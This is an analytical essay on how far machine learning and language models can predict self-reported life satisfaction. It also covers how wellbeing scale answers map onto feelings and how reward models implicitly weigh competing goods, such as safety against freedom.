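Most of the improvement came from the extra variables. In Germany, the long list raised the regression's score by 0.18, and switching from regression to boosting added another 0.03. Random forests did worse than regression on the long list in Germany and the US. Neural networks typically did no better than regression in preliminary tests, so the researchers dropped them.

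The gain from boosting is small but not trivial. When Oparina and colleagues removed health from the regression on the short list, its score fell by about 0.03. Boosting raised the score by about the same amount in Germany and by about a sixth as much in the UK. The tree-based methods also took roughly 100 times longer to run.

Oparina and colleagues conclude that an R-squared of around 0.30 is the highest achievable with current survey data. *Identifying the top predictors of student well-being across cultures* (2024) reports a similar result. A boosting model with 37 predictors explained 33.6% of the variation in students' life satisfaction in eight cultural contexts, and five predictors alone explained 31.2%. But this limit applies to what these surveys record. The long list more than doubled the German score, and nobody has shown that a different kind of question couldn't raise it again.

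Health, personal relationships, money and personality were the most important variables. Oparina and colleagues take this as validation of earlier research, in which people chose the variables by theory and intuition. The validation is partial, because the algorithms could pick only from questions that survey designers had thought worth asking. Some of the strongest predictors are also close to being measures of wellbeing themselves. In the UK, worrying a lot and feeling very relaxed were both in the top three.

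Tree-based models can also show the shape of a relationship without the researcher assuming one. Predicted satisfaction stopped rising with household income at about £40,000 in the UK and €50,000 in Germany. No plateau appeared in the US, but the American survey put everyone earning $100,000 or more in one band, which could hide one. In all three countries, satisfaction followed a U-shape with age up to about 70. The income result is relevant to the old argument that an extra pound matters less to the rich. However, it describes how people with different incomes answer, and doesn't show how changing someone's income would affect their answer.

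### How much of the error is noise

Even a model with complete information about a person's life could not predict exactly how satisfied she would say she is, because she might give a different answer next week. Her mood, the previous question and a wish to impress the interviewer can all affect her answer. Researchers estimate the size of this noise by asking the same people twice.

Suppose each answer is the sum of a stable state and a random error that is independent on each occasion. The correlation between the two answers then equals the stable state's share of the variance:

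$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var(state)}}{\mathrm{Var(state)} + \mathrm{Var(noise)}}$$

Oparina and colleagues use a correlation of 0.59, which Alan Krueger and David Schkade found for life satisfaction. This implies that 41% of the variance in answers is noise, so even a perfect model of people's stable states would reach an R-squared of only 0.59. The actual score of 0.30 is about half that maximum. It leaves 70% of the variance unexplained. Noise accounts for 41 of those 70 percentage points, or 59% of the squared error. The other 29 points, or 41% of the error, reflect real differences between people that the models missed.

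These shares depend heavily on the retest figure, and other studies of single questions report higher retest figures. *How did the beginnings of the global COVID-19 pandemic affect mental well-being?* cites a correlation of 0.67 after six weeks. *An Existential-Humanistic View of Personality Change* cites an average reliability of 0.72, which Lucas and Donnellan estimated from four national surveys.

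| Retest reliability | Noise as a share of variance in answers | Noise as a share of squared error when R-squared is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 41% | 59% |
| 0.67 | 33% | 47% |
| 0.72 | 28% | 40% |

Noise in people's answers probably accounts for two-fifths to three-fifths of the error. The more reliable the answers are, the more of the error comes from what the models fail to capture.

The calculation also misclassifies some things. If someone loses her job between the two interviews, the real fall in her satisfaction counts as noise. A bad mood that lasts through both interviews counts as part of her stable state, and so does a lifelong habit of never giving anything a 10, because the habit affects both answers equally.

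Combining several questions would reduce the noise. *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* (Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues, 2014) cites retest correlations of about 0.60 for single questions and 0.80 for the Satisfaction With Life Scale, which combines five. Much of what that scale measures also persists for years. *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.66 between scores six years apart.

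If two answers correlate at 0.59 on retest, the first alone predicts the second with an R-squared of 0.59 squared, or 0.35. One earlier answer to the same question therefore predicts slightly better than machine learning does using hundreds of other facts about a person's life.

The models look more useful as a supplement to asking people how satisfied they are. On the same assumptions, a single answer captures 59% of the variation in people's stable states, and a model with an R-squared of 0.30 captures about 51%. Because the two make different errors, combining them would capture about 71%. A survey that already collects the facts the model uses could get this improvement at almost no extra cost.

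### An accuracy of 94%

Some studies report much more impressive figures. Khan, Hasan and colleagues (2024) used a Danish survey of about 19,000 people aged 16 to 64 to predict whether each person was content or discontented. They reduced 243 questions to the 27 most useful and reported an accuracy of 93.8%.

Nearly everyone in the survey was content, however, so a model could reach high accuracy by classifying everyone as content. One of the comparison models seems to have done this. Its accuracy was 94.1%, slightly above the headline figure, but its macro F1 was only 48.5%. The F1 score for a group is high only if the model finds most of its members and rarely puts other people in it. Macro F1 is the plain average of the groups' scores, so the small discontented group counts as much as the large contented one. If 94.1% of people were content and a model classified everyone as content, its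 F1 would be 97% for the contented and zero for the discontented, which average to the reported 48.5%.

Khan and colleagues' best macro F1 with these methods was 73%, from a combination of three tree-based models that was 93.6% accurate. If about 6% of people were discontented, the reported figures imply that the combination found roughly half of them, and that slightly more than half of the people it labelled discontented were in fact content. This is better than labelling everyone content, but much weaker than "94% accurate" suggests. Two of the 27 questions were about depression and job satisfaction, which Oparina and colleagues would have excluded as too similar to what was being predicted.

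For a utilitarian, overlooking the discontented is an especially bad error, since they may be the people whose lives could improve most.

### Asking a language model

A language model can predict how satisfied people are without survey data of its own, because its training text already contains a great deal about what makes people satisfied. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested how accurate such predictions are. They took 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey and turned each person's details into a short description, such as a woman aged 25 to 34 with a full-time job and good health. Four models estimated how satisfied each person was.

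A linear regression's predictions were off by 1.37 points on average. Of the four language models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B did best, each off by 1.57 points, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku and then Gemma 3 27B, which was off by 1.80. If answers followed a bell curve with the survey's spread, predicting the average answer for everyone would also be off by about 1.8 points, so Gemma may have done no better than that.

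The comparison favours the regression, which had trained on around 50,000 answers to the same survey question, while the language models had seen none. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also asked the models for a number from 0 to 10, although the survey's scale starts at 1. Gemma's average prediction was one point below the real average, and even a small sample of real answers would have revealed this error.

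All the methods did worst on people who rated their satisfaction at 4 or below, and the language models were particularly inaccurate for this group. These models' predictions had standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.4 points, compared with 2.3 for the real answers. Even a well-calibrated model with an R-squared of 0.30 would have a standard deviation of only about 1.25, because its predictions should stay close to the average when the inputs provide little information. The narrow spread is not in itself a defect, but it makes the predictions a poor guide to how many people are miserable.

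The pattern of the errors is more worrying. The language models gave too little weight to income and to how free people felt, and too much to unemployment and poor health. Three of the four also gave too much weight to education. The models missed most of the differences between countries. After adjusting for people's circumstances, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. In the models' predictions, most countries were within half a point of the American level. The models placed Mexico, Colombia and Peru far too low, and Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe far too high, even though every description named the person's country.

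Errors were generally larger in countries with lower incomes and less internet access. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained too little text from these countries, and that the models were applying patterns learned from richer ones. The results for income support this explanation, because satisfaction rises more steeply with income in less developed countries, but the models predicted nearly the same slope everywhere.

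To test how models generalize what they learn, the researchers invented facts unrelated to satisfaction. They gave the models fabricated papers claiming, for example, that people who listen to unicorn voices are more satisfied and people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. They then asked about people with experiences the papers never mentioned, arranged in steps from unicorn voices to dinosaur companions, such as hearing messages from mythical beings or keeping an ancient dragon as a pet. The predictions of GPT, Gemma and Llama shifted gradually along this series. The shift reversed when the papers made the opposite claim, and papers on unrelated subjects did not produce this pattern. Claude's predictions moved in the same direction, but the change was not statistically significant.

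Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that the models rely on similarity of wording rather than on understanding. The experiment shows that similarity matters, but a sensible person who believed the papers might also guess that a dragon is more like a dinosaur than like a unicorn's voice. Because the facts were invented, there is no correct answer to judge the guess against. The result matters more alongside the models' errors about education. People often write as if schooling brings satisfaction, but the survey shows only a weak link once other circumstances are taken into account.

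The researchers also tried to correct Claude's predictions by telling it that people in Sub-Saharan Africa tend to report lower satisfaction. Its errors there fell substantially, though a gap remained. Its predictions for Latin America and other regions also changed, even though the added sentence was not about them.

### Newer models

The four models in that experiment were small or are now old. In September 2026, one of the researchers ran a larger test on six current models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) reports this test, which covered 93,901 people from 66 countries and mainly examined whether the models reproduce how satisfaction varies within groups.

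Within income groups, the models' predictions varied 24% to 60% less than people's answers. Gemini's varied the most, but some of that variation is probably error. A well-calibrated model's predictions would vary that much only if its R-squared were almost 0.6, which is close to the limit set by the noise in people's answers.

The models were much better at predicting which groups vary more in satisfaction. Satisfaction varies more among poor people than among richer ones, and after Powdthavee adjusted for each model's narrower spread, all six models' predictions did too. They also correctly showed more variation among the unemployed and among people who felt little control over their lives. When he removed income from the descriptions of 2,000 people, Claude's pattern hardly changed, so it must have come from other details, which included occupation, hardship and social class. Linear regression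 also produced too narrow a spread but got the pattern roughly right.

A charity could use such predictions to decide where to look for very dissatisfied people, but not to count them, because the models often got the numbers wrong. The results also don't show whether newer models still understate the differences in average satisfaction between countries.

The evidence from 2026 on predicting individual answers is discouraging. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares four language models with simple statistical methods on general survey questions. On the General Social Survey, a US study of attitudes, a lookup based on demographic group predicted 58.9% of answers correctly. The best language model only matched it, while a trained logistic regression reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the language models were 14 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the lookup when asked for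 a single answer. The questions were not specifically about wellbeing, but predicting how satisfied someone says they are is the same task of predicting one person's answer from a general description.

### One person or a whole population

Social media posts and phone records might reveal things that surveys leave out. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used the Facebook likes of about 58,000 volunteers to predict their traits. Its predictions of life satisfaction correlated with questionnaire scores at only 0.17, an R-squared of about 0.03.

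Predictions for whole populations can be much more accurate. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared 1.5 billion tweets from 1,208 American counties with 1.7 million telephone interviews. County estimates from models trained on the language of the tweets correlated with the interview results at up to 0.64. Counting happy and unhappy words gave inconsistent results, partly because people in different regions use the same words differently. Removing three very common words from the count noticeably improved the estimates.

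Phones and watches could add continuous records of sleep, movement and social contact. *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data* (2026) notes that most studies still examine only a few such influences at a time and argues for models that combine them. Whether such models would exceed the ceiling of 0.30 depends on how much the new records add to what people already report about their health and relationships.

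A population's average answer is easier to predict than one person's because individual errors partly cancel, as Edgeworth expected when he defended averaging many poor observations. If a model is typically off by 1.9 points for each person and the errors are independent, its estimate of the average for 1,000 people is typically off by 0.06 points.

The language models of 2025 overestimated how satisfied Ethiopians say they are on average, and describing a million more Ethiopians to them would not have corrected the error. Interviewing 1,000 Ethiopians would give the national average to within about 0.15 points without a model. Predictors would be most useful where nobody has done such a survey, but without a survey nobody can check them for this kind of bias.

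## What a point on a wellbeing scale measures

Each person interviewed has to turn a feeling of satisfaction into a number. Nobody knows the rule they use, which economists call the *reporting function*. Interviewing enough people can therefore establish their average answer, but not how satisfied they feel, which is what utility means here.

### What a model learns from the answers

If s_i is how satisfied person *i* feels and r_i is her answer, then

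$$r_i = R_i(s_i)$$

where R_i is her reporting function. If R were the same straight line for everybody, researchers could put the answers into the utilitarian formula in place of the feelings. But R may be curved, so that going from 8 to 9 takes a larger rise in satisfaction than going from 4 to 5. It may also differ between people, so that Ann's 7 reflects more satisfaction than Ben's. The economist Andrew Oswald pointed out in 2008 that researchers could recover people's feelings from their answers if they knew R. They can find the equivalent rule for loudness by comparing people's ratings with the measured sound, but they have no outside measure of satisfaction.

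A wellbeing predictor learns from people's answers, so training pulls each prediction towards the average answer of people in the same recorded circumstances, which is an average of R_i(s_i) and not of s_i. More data bring the prediction closer to that average, but they can't show how far apart two answers are in feeling, because people with different feelings and a different reporting function could have given exactly the same answers. If a developer changed every 9 to a 12 and every 10 to a 20 and retrained the model, it would learn to predict the new labels, and its accuracy would not show which labels were closer to people's feelings.

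### Reversing a comparison

Suppose everyone in group X answers 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, while half of group Y answer 3 and half answer 8. Group Y has the higher average, 5.5 against 5. But if the feeling behind a 5 is closer to the feeling behind an 8 than equal spacing would put it, we might relabel the 5 as 6. The order of the answers stays the same, but X now has the higher average, 6 against 5.5. X ranks higher whenever the difference in feeling between a 3 and a 5 is larger than the difference between a 5 and an 8.

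Relabelling can't reverse some comparisons of averages. If half of Y had answered 6 and half 8, everyone in Y would be above everyone in X under any labels that kept the order. In the original example, half of Y are below everyone in X and half are above, so the result can depend on the labels. Relabelling can't change which of two medians is higher, but a utilitarian wants totals, which depend on averages.

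Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that real data are unlikely ever to meet the conditions for ranking two groups' average happiness without further assumptions. One reason is that many surveys offer only a few answers, such as "very happy" and "pretty happy", and people who give the same answer may feel quite different. Researchers often deal with this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang show that even under this assumption, the ranking is secure only if happiness varies by exactly the same amount in both groups.

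To see why, suppose group A has the higher mean, and replace every level of happiness *s* with e^{cs}, where *c* is a positive number. This stretches the top of the scale but keeps the order. For a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the new average is

$$\exp\left(c\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\sigma^2\right)$$

The variance matters more as *c* grows, so if B's happiness varies more than A's, B overtakes A once *c* exceeds 2(μ_A − μ_B)/(σ_B² − σ_A²). If A's happiness varies more, B can overtake A when the bottom of the scale is stretched instead.

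The stretching required differs greatly between cases. If A leads by 0.2 and the variances are 1 and 1.2, *c* must exceed 2, so each step up the scale must be worth more than seven times the step below. If A leads by 0.05 and the variances are 1 and 1.3, each step must be worth only 1.4 times the one below.

Bond and Lang used transformations they consider plausible to reverse standard results in nine areas of happiness research. Their companion paper, also called *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, lists the areas, which include the U-shaped relation between happiness and age and the effects of marriage, children and disability.

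Many economists had thought this question settled. Ferrer-i-Carbonell and Frijters (2004) found that results barely changed when researchers assumed that satisfaction follows a bell curve instead of treating the answers as equally spaced. However, Fabian et al. (2024) point out that the two methods make closely related assumptions. When the answers roughly follow a bell curve, assuming that satisfaction does too amounts to assuming that the answers are equally spaced, so the agreement between the methods did little to settle the question.

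### How uneven the steps are

The fact that some relabelling would reverse a result doesn't make that relabelling believable. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, therefore measured how far people's use of the scale departs from equal steps. They take the gaps in feeling between neighbouring answers and compute

$$C = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps}}{\text{largest possible standard deviation of the gaps}}$$

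C is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap covers the whole range and the others are zero. In the example of X and Y, the averages become equal at a C of about 0.05. Relabelling 5 as 6 gives a C of about 0.10 if the labels around it are spaced as evenly as possible.

In April 2026, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in the UK and the US how satisfied they were, on a scale from 0 to 10. They then showed each person a line with a slider for every answer. The sliders for 0 and 10 were fixed at the ends, and the others started in random positions. People had to arrange these so that the distances matched how they had understood the numbers. Among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, C averaged 0.174. This average is corrected for people who hadn't moved the sliders far enough and for the roughly 36% who said they had meant to space them equally. Very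 few people had a C above 0.5.

People may not know how they use a scale, so Kaiser and Lepinteur compared this result with those from other methods. In one survey, they told a random subset of respondents to treat the steps as equal, and compared their answers with everyone else's. They also asked people to rate their height and weight from 0 to 10 and then give the actual figures, to see how many centimetres or kilograms separate one answer from the next.

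| Method | Average C |
|---|---|
| Arranging sliders | 0.17 |
| Stating the size of each gap | 0.12 |
| Telling some people to use equal steps | 0.12 |
| Rating one's own height | 0.14 |
| Rating one's own weight | 0.17 to 0.24 |

The agreement is encouraging because the methods could easily have disagreed, though the last two assume that people use numbers for their feelings the same way they use them for their bodies. Kaiser and Lepinteur call the departures from equal steps mild and treat values of C up to about 0.20 as plausible. "Mild" is generous, because sliders left in their random positions would have given an average C of about 0.3. But people's departures from equal steps seem to follow no common pattern. If Ann stretches the step from 3 to 4 and Ben the step from 8 to 9, the distortions partly cancel in an average, so the steps may be closer to equal for a population than for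 the typical person in it.

### Stable signs and unstable ratios

Kaiser and Lepinteur also reproduced 1,610 regressions from 73 papers published in leading economics journals between 2010 and 2025. Each coefficient in these regressions measures how much reported satisfaction differs with a factor such as marriage when the other recorded factors stay the same. About 60% of the 28,522 coefficients can change sign under some relabelling that keeps the order of the answers, and about 25% can do so under a plausible one.

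These percentages exaggerate the threat to published findings, because 81% of the coefficients are for background variables that the papers didn't report. Plausible relabellings almost never changed the sign of results that the papers discussed and found statistically significant at the 5% level. In the five top journals, about 41% of wellbeing coefficients could change sign under some relabelling, compared with 44% to 58% for scales of trust, attitudes to risk, political preferences and other attitudes. So Bond and Lang are right that reversals are logically possible, but most well-supported findings about whether something goes with higher or lower satisfaction hold under plausible relabellings.

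A utilitarian calculation also requires knowing how much better or worse things are. In nine studies that included both unemployment and household income, Kaiser and Lepinteur divided the loss in satisfaction from unemployment by the gain from a one-unit rise in the logarithm of income. The average ratio could lie between 2 and 5 under plausible renumberings of the points on the satisfaction scale, and between 1 and 10 under any renumbering that kept the points in order.

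Suppose a city can either save one person from unemployment or raise 35 people's incomes by 10%, and that these coefficients measure real effects. If the ratio is 2, 21 such raises add as much satisfaction as losing a job takes away, so the city should raise incomes. If the ratio is 5, it would take about 52 raises to make up for the lost job, so the city should save the job. The right policy depends on the ratio, so knowing that unemployment is bad and income is good isn't enough to choose one.

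Kaiser and Lepinteur used answers from 1.2 million Americans to estimate how much extra income would make up for being unemployed, starting from the median income of $54,000. If the steps on the scale are equal, the estimate is about $226,000 a year. If the steps can be unequal, with C up to 0.20, it ranges from $186,000 to $312,000. If any order-preserving relabelling is allowed, the estimate has no meaningful upper limit, because some relabellings shrink the effect of income almost to nothing. Estimates from a wellbeing predictor trained on the same answers would have the same uncertainty, however accurately it predicted those answers.

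Rounding can also distort the ratio. Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that many people choose only from a few prominent numbers on the scale, and that education and, to a lesser extent, income predict who does this. After modelling the answers these people would have given on the full scale, Barrington-Leigh concludes that earlier research consistently underestimated how much income adds to satisfaction. Rounding had also made education appear to add little satisfaction, or even reduce it, once researchers adjusted for income.

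### Whether one person's 7 is another's 7

Even equal steps within each person's scale would not make answers comparable between people. To add up gains and losses, a utilitarian needs one step on Ann's scale to be as large as one step on Ben's. Telling which of them is worse off also requires the same number to stand for the same level of satisfaction on both scales.

There is a reason to expect people to use the scale in roughly the same way. People who answer a survey generally want the researcher to understand them, much as the philosopher Paul Grice said people cooperate in conversation. The survey doesn't define the numbers exactly, and people can't consult each other, so they have to guess how others will use the scale. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people in this position often settle on whatever option stands out. Equal steps between the numbers stand out more than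 any particular curve, and the natural endpoints are the best and worst that people actually experience. If most people reason this way, even without noticing, a 7 from one person will mean roughly the same thing as a 7 from another.

A 2018 YouGov survey that asked Americans and Britons to score words from 0 to 10 fits this account. "Good" averaged 7.08 in the US and 6.92 in the UK. The two groups attach similar numbers to the word, but they may not use it for equally strong feelings.

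Random differences in how people use a scale mostly cancel out in large groups, but differences between groups don't. Bond and Lang's tests consistently rejected the hypothesis that different groups translate their wellbeing into answers in the same way (that they share one "reporting function"). However, such tests can reject the hypothesis even when the differences are small.

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, looked for these differences directly. They asked 3,358 American workers on Mechanical Turk to answer 33 questions about their wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 100. They also asked calibration questions, whose true answers should be the same for everyone. Some were visual, such as how dark a grey circle or how curved a line was.

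People who gave the pictures higher ratings also tended to rate their own lives higher. The correlation was only 0.12, but a circle's darkness has nothing to do with wellbeing, so the correlation probably reflects a general habit of choosing high numbers. People who spread their picture ratings more widely also tended to spread their wellbeing ratings more widely, again with a correlation of 0.12.

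Answers to the full set of calibration questions varied with age, income, employment, marital status, education and religiousness. Wellbeing predictors often use these characteristics as inputs. If married people tend to choose higher numbers for everything, a predictor will learn to predict higher answers for them, and a government using it would mistake part of that habit for satisfaction.

### What the corrections assume

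Benjamin and colleagues found that people's answers to calibration questions are related by approximately straight lines. They can therefore describe a person's use of the scale with two numbers:

$$r_i = a_i + b_i h$$

Here *h* is the answer an average user of the scale would give to the same question. The shifter, a_i, moves all of person *i*'s answers up or down, and the stretcher, b_i, spreads them out or squeezes them together. Suppose Ben rates one circle 40 and another 60, while the average person rates them 30 and 70. His stretcher is 0.5 and his shifter is 25. If his satisfaction then rises 10 points on his own scale, from 50 to 60, it rises 20 points on the common scale, from 50 to 70.

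These corrections barely changed how life satisfaction varied with people's circumstances, but they changed several of the results for anxiety. Groups of people used the scale in nearly the same way around 70, the average answer for life satisfaction, and differed more around the average for anxiety. Removing random response error and differences in scale use cut the variation in wellbeing between people by more than half, so raw answers may greatly exaggerate inequality in wellbeing. As a check, Benjamin and colleagues applied the same method to people's ratings of their own height, and the corrected ratings matched their actual heights more closely.

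The method assumes that everyone sees the same circle and that people use numbers the same way when rating their satisfaction as when answering calibration questions. The second assumption is only partly true, since Benjamin and colleagues attribute about three-fifths of the differences in scale use to habits that carry over from one topic to another. Rescaling everyone's answers to the same average and spread would avoid the need for calibration questions, but it would erase any real differences in how well people's lives are going.

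Vignettes are calibration questions about wellbeing itself. In one set, Benjamin and colleagues asked people to imagine having the good or bad memory described in a short text, with the rest of their lives unchanged, and to rate their ability to remember things. The correction assumes that everyone imagines the same situation and judges it by the standard they apply to their real lives. The economist Angus Deaton objected that people may be unable to imagine a life very different from their own. People also fill in missing details from their own lives, as these instructions asked. This could help explain why average ratings of the vignettes correlated with wellbeing answers at 0.39, far more than ratings of the pictures did.

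Response times may help distinguish between people who choose the same answer. Kaiser and Lepinteur describe a proposal by Liu and Netzer (2023), who argue that people answer faster when their feelings are further from the boundary between two answers. Someone who says "very happy" at once is probably happier than someone who hesitates before choosing it over "pretty happy". Response times could therefore supply the information Bond and Lang found missing about differences between people who give the same answer, but only if speed reflects distance from the boundary. If one group reads or clicks faster, its members' feelings will look more extreme than they are.

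People may also change how they use the scale over time. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) report that Ukrainians are about as satisfied with their lives on the scale now as they were before the war. They suggest this is because people reinterpret the scale as their circumstances change. They correct for this by combining people's current ratings with their ratings of the past, and find that American wellbeing rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, although uncorrected answers had shown little lasting improvement. The correction depends on people remembering their past accurately. If they remember it as worse than it was, the correction will show an improvement that didn't happen.

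*Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time* proposes using behaviour to check whether people's use of the scale has changed. If people now need to be happier to give the same answer, a low answer should be a weaker sign that someone is about to make a major life change. The test would need to allow for other reasons behaviour changes, such as divorce becoming easier.

None of these methods can easily distinguish differences in how people use numbers from differences in their capacity for feeling. If poor memory distresses Ben more than Ann, he may rate the same vignette lower than she does. The correction would treat his lower rating as a stricter use of the scale and raise his answers about his own memory, removing a real difference in how they feel. Pictures of circles avoid this mistake because they involve nobody's wellbeing. But the man in Robbins's example could agree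 with everyone else about how dark each circle was and still insist that his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from the same income.

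## Weighing different goods on one scale

People who answer a survey question about life satisfaction do the hardest weighing themselves. They decide how much their health counts against their freedom or friendships, and report only the result. A developer who trains a reward model or a wellbeing function takes over part of this weighing, because the model has to give each outcome a single score even though outcomes differ in many ways. Below, utility means satisfied preference unless otherwise stated.

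### How one score prices one good in another

*Scalarisation* turns several separate scores into one, usually by a weighted sum:

$$R = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

Here r_k is an option's score on good *k*, and w_k is the weight of that good. The ratio of two weights is the exchange rate between the two goods. If safety has a weight of 3 and freedom a weight of 1, one point of safety makes up for the loss of three points of freedom.

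Engineers sometimes write the weights down. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes the planning software in self-driving cars, which picks the path with the lowest weighted total of penalties covering safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use. Engineers adjust the weights until the car drives well in test scenarios. The weights distribute risk on every trip, though nobody claims that they express a defensible view of who should bear how much.

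A reward model has no such list of weights, but it still implies exchange rates. Suppose annotators compare descriptions of care homes that give the number of hours a day residents may go out alone and the number of falls each resident has in a year. An extra hour multiplies the odds that annotators choose a home by 1.65, and one fewer fall multiplies them by 4.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score rises by the logarithms of these numbers, 0.5 and 1.5, so preventing one fall a year raises the score as much as allowing three more hours out alone a day. No annotator or developer specified that rate. It might have been different if the developer had recruited residents instead of nurses, or had told the annotators to put safety first.

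In a neural network, the rate can also change from one description to the next. This can be sensible, since an hour outside probably matters more to someone who otherwise gets none, but it can also reflect gaps in the examples. If the homes with fewer falls were always more restrictive, the choices would provide little evidence of how annotators weigh each good separately, and the rate would depend largely on how the developer built the network.

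### Compromises that a weighted sum misses

Suppose a family is choosing among three homes.

| Home | Safety | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Locked ward | 10 | 0 |
| Open house | 0 | 10 |
| House with a walled garden | 4 | 4 |

No home beats the walled garden on both goods, so economists would call it efficient. But it never has the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. If safety has weight *w* and freedom has weight 1 − *w*, the locked ward scores 10*w* and the open house scores 10(1 − *w*), so one of them always scores at least 5. The garden, with 4 of each good, always scores 4. If it offered 6 of each, it would win for any *w* between 0.4 and 0.6.

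On a graph with safety on one axis and freedom on the other, the garden lies below the straight line joining the other two homes. A weighted sum can select only options on the outer edge of the *convex hull*, the shape a rubber band would make around all the options. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) list this as one of the structural limits of training chatbots on a single reward.

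Missing the garden is sometimes right. A resident who could alternate between the locked ward and the open house would average 5 on each good, which is better than the garden. But if she must live in one place and wants a tolerable amount of both goods, the garden may be the right choice. A single score can rank the garden first as long as it isn't a weighted sum. Multiplying safety by freedom, for example, gives the garden 16 and the others zero. A reward model trained on whole descriptions can learn a curved function like this, so the problem mainly affects developers who train a separate model for each good and add up the results.

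Bao and colleagues also object that a weighted sum lets a high score on one good hide a serious failure on another. With equal weights, a reply that scores 9 for helpfulness and −3 for safety beats one that scores 2 for each. Someone who sees only the totals, 6 and 4, can't tell that the winning reply was unsafe.

### Values without a common measure

A developer could fix these problems by choosing a better formula. Some philosophers doubt that a correct formula exists.

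Isaiah Berlin, a philosopher and historian of ideas, argued that liberty, equality, justice and mercy often conflict and that no common measure ranks them. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) stresses that Berlin thought there were no correct weights to discover, not just that we don't know them. Joseph Raz gave a more exact definition in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Raz also argued that refusing to trade a good can be part of what it means to have it, and that someone who would put a price on a friendship, for example, has misunderstood what friendship is.

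As the philosopher Ruth Chang points out, a choice can be easy even when there is no unit for comparing the options. There may be no such unit for the enjoyment of watching television and that of falling in love, but few people would struggle to choose between them. Chang's *small-improvement argument* tries to show that some other options do resist ranking. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) explains the argument using Chang's example of two desserts.

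Suppose you taste an apple pie and a lemon sorbet, and neither tastes better than the other. Adding whipped cream improves the pie. If the pie and the sorbet had tasted equally good, the pie with cream would now taste better than the sorbet. But you may still find that neither is better, in which case the original pie and the sorbet were not equally good. Chang concludes that options can stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being *on a par*. A utility function cannot represent this relation, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

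A sceptic might say that one dessert really is better and you just can't tell which. Chang chose taste to block this reply, because people seem to have the final say on what tastes good to them. But their authority may be less complete than she needs, since people can be unsure whether today's headache is worse than yesterday's, and a difference in pleasure could be real but too small to notice. According to Wang, a minority of philosophers hold that every hard choice has a right answer that we don't know. Others think "better" is vague in these cases, as "bald" is for a man with some hair.

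A hedonistic utilitarian can reply to Berlin that liberty and equality matter only through the pleasure they bring, so pleasure is the common measure. This reply doesn't work against Chang, because the dessert example concerns only how good two things taste. If two pleasures of the same kind can be on a par, then pleasure may not have a single scale either.

### What parity would look like in choices

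A developer could test the small-improvement argument against people's choices. Suppose people choose the pie over the sorbet half the time, and the pie with cream over the plain pie 99% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model must then give the plain pie and the sorbet the same score, and the pie with cream a score 4.6 points higher. It therefore has to predict that people will also choose the pie with cream over the sorbet 99% of the time.

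Someone who finds the pie and the sorbet on a par might choose pie with cream (A+) over sorbet (B) only 55% of the time, a gap of 0.2 points. The cream would then be worth 4.6 points when compared with plain pie but 0.2 points when compared with sorbet, and no set of scores can reproduce both figures. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores get the gaps wrong for all three pairs.

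| Comparison | Share choosing the first option | Best Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 50% | 34% |
| A+ or A | 99% | 83% |
| A+ or B | 55% | 71% |

The misfit is observable, but it does not prove that the desserts are on a par, because a single utility scale can produce all three percentages if comparisons between unlike things are noisier. The two pies differ in only one respect, so they are easy to compare, whereas the pie and the sorbet differ in many, and someone may think about texture on one occasion and sweetness on another. If the noise follows a bell curve, it would have to be about 18.5 times as large for pie against sorbet as for pie against pie. The pattern therefore counts against Bradley–Terry's assumption that noise is equal in every comparison, but a single scale may still be correct.

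Wang argues that choices alone can never identify incommensurability, because equality and uncertainty can produce the same behaviour. Developers could let annotators answer "neither is better, and they aren't equal", but Wang doubts that most people could reliably distinguish this from being indifferent or unsure. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) are more confident that people's preferences have real gaps, and cite experiments in support.

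Under either explanation, a developer should distrust the learned exchange rates. If people's choices are noisier when they compare unlike goods, an improvement will look smaller in those comparisons than in ones where everything else stays the same. The estimated value of the cream will then depend on which pairs the developer happened to show.

### Whether one number can express any goal

Defenders of a single scale point out that people have to choose between different goods anyway, and they argue that refusing to state the weights only hides them. When a donor's liver becomes available, for example, someone must decide how far it may travel. Wang describes a rule that ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance. Under a rule written without numbers, some livers would still go to nearby patients instead of sicker ones far away, and anyone could estimate the implied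 penalty from those decisions.

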